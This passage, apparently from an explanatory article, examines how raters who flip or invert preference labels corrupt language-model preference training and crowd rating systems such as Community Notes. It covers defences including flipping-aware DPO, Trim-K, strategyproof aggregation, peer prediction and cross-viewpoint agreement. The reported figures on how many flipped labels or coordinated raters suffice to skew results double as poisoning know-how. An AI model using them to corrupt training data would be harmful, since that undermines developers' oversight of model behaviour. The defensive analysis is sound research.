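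A small second model estimates ε for each comparison from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their scores are. Training alternates between this model and the language model. In one experiment, software flipped some of the labels in a public dataset, and the researchers measured how often a one-billion-parameter model then gave the better answer a higher score on clean test comparisons:

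| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO that assumes one flip rate for all labels | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The advantage was smaller when an AI judge compared the models' written answers with those of the starting model. With 40% of labels flipped, the flipping-aware model won 69.8% of these comparisons and the ordinary one 64.4%. The software also chose which labels to flip using the kinds of features the method was designed to look for. Raters who oppose warnings would flip labels for a reason that isn't among those features.

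A company could add the presence of a warning as a feature, but the votes alone can't show how many labels raters flipped. If answers with warnings get 60% of the votes, it could be that 60% of raters prefer them and nobody flips, or that 70% prefer them and a quarter of the labels are flipped. If the company used the second explanation when the first was true, its method would correct sincere dissent as if it were an error.

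*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes another method, Trim-K, which assumes only that an attacker flipped at most *K* labels. Trim-K removes the *K* comparisons that would change training most if someone flipped their labels, without trying to work out which labels are false. The removed comparisons are those whose two answers differ most in a numerical summary of the text.

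In a stress test with 160,000 comparisons, Yang and colleagues flipped the 48,000 labels with the most potential influence and measured each trained model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from a model trained on clean labels. Trim-K reduced this divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker who aimed for a particular result, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with a similar method that kept all the data.

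Trim-K discards *K* comparisons even if all of them are honest, and with fewer flips that loss can outweigh the benefit. The mathematical guarantees also apply to a simplified kind of model. The methods make different assumptions about who flips labels and when:

| Method | Who flips labels | When they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability weighting | Particular raters | Equally often on every comparison |
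| DPO with one flip rate | Anyone | Equally often on every comparison |
| Flipping-aware DPO | Anyone | More often on comparisons with certain features |
| Trim-K | Anyone, including a skilled attacker | On any comparisons, up to a total of *K* |

Targeted opposition comes from particular raters on particular kinds of comparison, and none of these methods is designed for that combination.

### Making honesty pay

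Some raters exaggerate because they want to influence the model. Strategyproof aggregation combines their votes in a way that makes exaggeration useless. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the goal as follows, where *J<sub>i</sub>* measures how well the trained model serves rater *i*'s true preferences:

$$E\big[J_i(\text{honest labels})\big] \;\ge\; E\big[J_i(\text{any other labels})\big]$$

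*E* is the expected value. The inequality has to hold for every rater, whatever the others do. A weaker version allows raters a small gain from lying.

Suppose five raters say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the company uses the average, 4.8, the rater who wants 7 can raise it to 5.4 by saying 10. If the company uses the median, the middle answer, the result stays at 5 whether he says 7 or 10. No rater can move the median closer to the level he wants by lying.

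But strategyproof rules work on people who want a model that suits them, and a contrary rater may not care whether it does, as long as it doesn't suit the company. Suppose the company wants caution, and a rater whose honest answer is 6 says 0 to annoy it. The median falls from 5 to 4, further from his own preference, but he is satisfied because the company is worse off.

Payment could give a rater another reason to be honest. In what economists call peer prediction, his pay depends on how his answers relate to other people's, so the company doesn't need to know the right answer. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with showing that such payments can encourage truthful reports.

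In a simple version, the company bases each rater's bonus on how much more often his votes match another rater's on the same comparison than on unrelated ones. Suppose honest raters match each other on 68% of shared comparisons and an inverter matches them on 32%, as in the earlier example. If the answers appear in random order, votes on unrelated comparisons match half the time. With a stake of $1, an honest rater earns 18 cents per comparison on average, and a uniform inverter loses 18 cents. Inverting therefore costs 36 cents a vote, and a rater who values his revenge at more than that will keep inverting.

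Targeted opposition costs a rater less. If other raters prefer the answer with a warning by 60% to 40%, voting against it costs only 20 cents, and if they prefer it by 51% to 49%, it costs 2 cents. The payment therefore does least to discourage contrary votes on close comparisons, where they matter most. Honesty also pays only if other raters are honest, so a new rater on a team that always rejects warnings would earn more by rejecting them too.

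A sincere dissenter who knows how the others vote has the same financial reason to abandon his opinion. More elaborate schemes try to avoid this, but raters can find them hard to understand or trust. The Bayesian truth serum, a related scheme, didn't make survey participants more candid.

### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, has to deal with people who vote against one side. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the program's original title, describe an algorithm that looks for notes with support from people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

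$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

μ (mu) is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i<sub>u</sub>* is how lenient this user is. *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm works out from the ratings alone. Their product is positive if the user and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. What remains is *i<sub>n</sub>*, the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The basic rule publishes a note if *i<sub>n</sub>* is above 0.4 and *f<sub>n</sub>* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

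An invented example shows how this works. Two groups of equal size have viewpoints of +1 and −1, μ is 0.5, and everyone is equally lenient. A bloc that makes up a quarter of the second group rejects every note that favors the first group's side:

| Note | Helpful votes, first group | Helpful votes, second group | Helpfulness (*i<sub>n</sub>*) | Viewpoint (*f<sub>n</sub>*) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
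| Good note, everyone honest | 95% | 95% | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
| Partisan note | 95% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.40 | No |
| Good note that the bloc rejects | 95% | 71% | 0.33 | 0.12 | No |

The formula attributes part of the bloc's opposition to viewpoint, but the note's helpfulness still falls. Because notes need support from both sides, a bloc can't easily get its own partisan notes published, but it can block good notes by withholding its support. The bloc in the example is only an eighth of all raters.

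*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running the program's actual code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of raters marked down every helpful note from one side, the share of that side's notes that were published fell from around 20% to 1%, while notes from the other side were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate by viewpoint, a group as small as 5% of raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes it targeted.

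Raters who marked down helpful notes from both sides did even more damage. When they made up about 12% of raters, they could stop every helpful note from being published. Community Notes removes raters who disagree too often with its final decisions, and this filter caught most of these raters while they were few. Once they reached about 12%, their ratings had changed those decisions, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

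Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as not helpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though other ratings could have contributed. The magazine's research center found at least twenty similar requests by this channel and another.

Goyal and colleagues also point out that the algorithm treats new users as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, and that neutral users have the most influence on a note's helpfulness. Their solution multiplies *i<sub>n</sub>* by a number for each rater, which is high if their ratings follow the quality of notes and zero if they don't. On 45 million real ratings, the new version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the old one's accuracy, and simulated attacks changed its results less. Because the number can't be negative, this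 method ignores an inverter's ratings instead of reversing them.

A company could adapt the Community Notes approach to preference labels by estimating how strongly each rater favors or opposes warnings, then scoring answers higher when both kinds of rater like them. The company would need several raters for each comparison. Unlike Community Notes, which can leave a disputed note unpublished, a chatbot has to give some answer.

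### Replacing raters with AI judges

Having a language model compare answers according to written rules removes the contrary motive from each label, though people elsewhere in the process can still act on one. A model can also judge far more pairs than people can.

People still write the rules, and one who dislikes caution can influence every label, whereas a rater influences only his own. But colleagues can read a rule and argue about it, while they can't see a rater's motives. The judge may also have learned what counts as a good answer from earlier human ratings, including any contrary ones.

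Developers then need human labels to check how well the judge works. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer answers with warnings, but 10% of the people who supply the validation labels refuse to vote for such answers, so only 54% of the labels favor them. A developer is choosing between a judge that prefers warnings 60% of the time and one that prefers them 54% of the time. The second looks like the better match, so the developer uses it on millions of comparisons.

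AI judges also have weaknesses, such as repeating the same errors and changing their judgments under pressure. They are most useful for work that raters resent and software can't check, such as long comparisons of similar answers, provided the company keeps a smaller, better-treated group of people to check the results.

### The cost to sincere minorities

Any method that reduces the influence of raters who disagree can also discount honest opinions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters always vote against warnings out of spite. Of the other 950, 570 prefer answers with warnings and 380 sincerely don't. True support is 60%, but warnings get only 57% of the votes. If the company then halves the weight of everyone who votes against warnings, measured support rises to 73%, and the error grows from 3 percentage points to 13.

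Raters may also change their votes if they know that disagreement reduces their influence. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring users on whether their ratings matched the final decisions, and new users had to reach a certain score before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the remaining minority raters moved closer to the center on average. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes.

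Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change. The correlation between a person's rating of a note and how well the note matched their viewpoint was 0.79 before the change and 0.53 afterwards. They interpret the overall pattern as strategic conformity, but people may also have started paying more attention to quality. Other events, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, could also have contributed. Users who had experienced the change shifted more than those who joined later, which supports the explanation based on scoring but doesn't prove it.

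One proposed method weights people by how predictable their ratings are, instead of how often they agree with the majority. It first estimates each person's usual leniency and viewpoint, then measures how much their ratings vary around the predictions. Someone whose ratings vary half as much as another's gets four times the weight. A person with a consistent minority opinion would therefore keep full influence.

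Weighting raters by consistency protects sincere dissenters, but it also protects consistent saboteurs. Goyal and colleagues object that any method that equates consistency with quality will treat a partisan as reliable if their ratings are easy to predict. Their own method avoids this by rewarding ratings that agree with the estimated quality of notes. But everyone's ratings determine that estimate, so the method can undervalue sincere dissenters in a minority that judges quality differently.

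### Matching the remedy to the opposition

The best remedy depends on what the raters oppose and how they vote:

| Kind of opposition | Most suitable remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Voting against what the company seems to want | Hide which answer it favors | The guidelines may reveal it |
| Anger at rules or quality checks | Explain them and let raters object in writing | Little direct evidence |
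| A grudge over pay or dismissals | Treat raters better | The effect on labels is unknown |
| Voting against the majority | Don't show how others voted | Raters may guess |
| Uniform inversion | Reliability weighting with some gold items | Needs overlapping comparisons |
| Targeted opposition by a few raters | Test them with randomized cues, then collect new labels for the affected comparisons | Expensive and easily confused with sincere dissent |
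| Exaggeration to influence the model | Strategyproof aggregation | Doesn't deter people who act out of spite |
| A bloc that promotes its own side | Require agreement across viewpoints | The bloc can still block the other side |
| A skilled attacker | Trim-K or a similar defense | Discards honest data |

The safest first step is to change the task and working conditions, because this doesn't require the company to decide whose opinion counts. If the company also adjusts the labels, it should keep the originals and train one reward model on each version. Where the two models rank answers differently, it can ask new raters to compare those answers without telling them what is in dispute. If the new raters agree with the original labels on answers with warnings, for example, the adjustment has probably removed sincere opinions.
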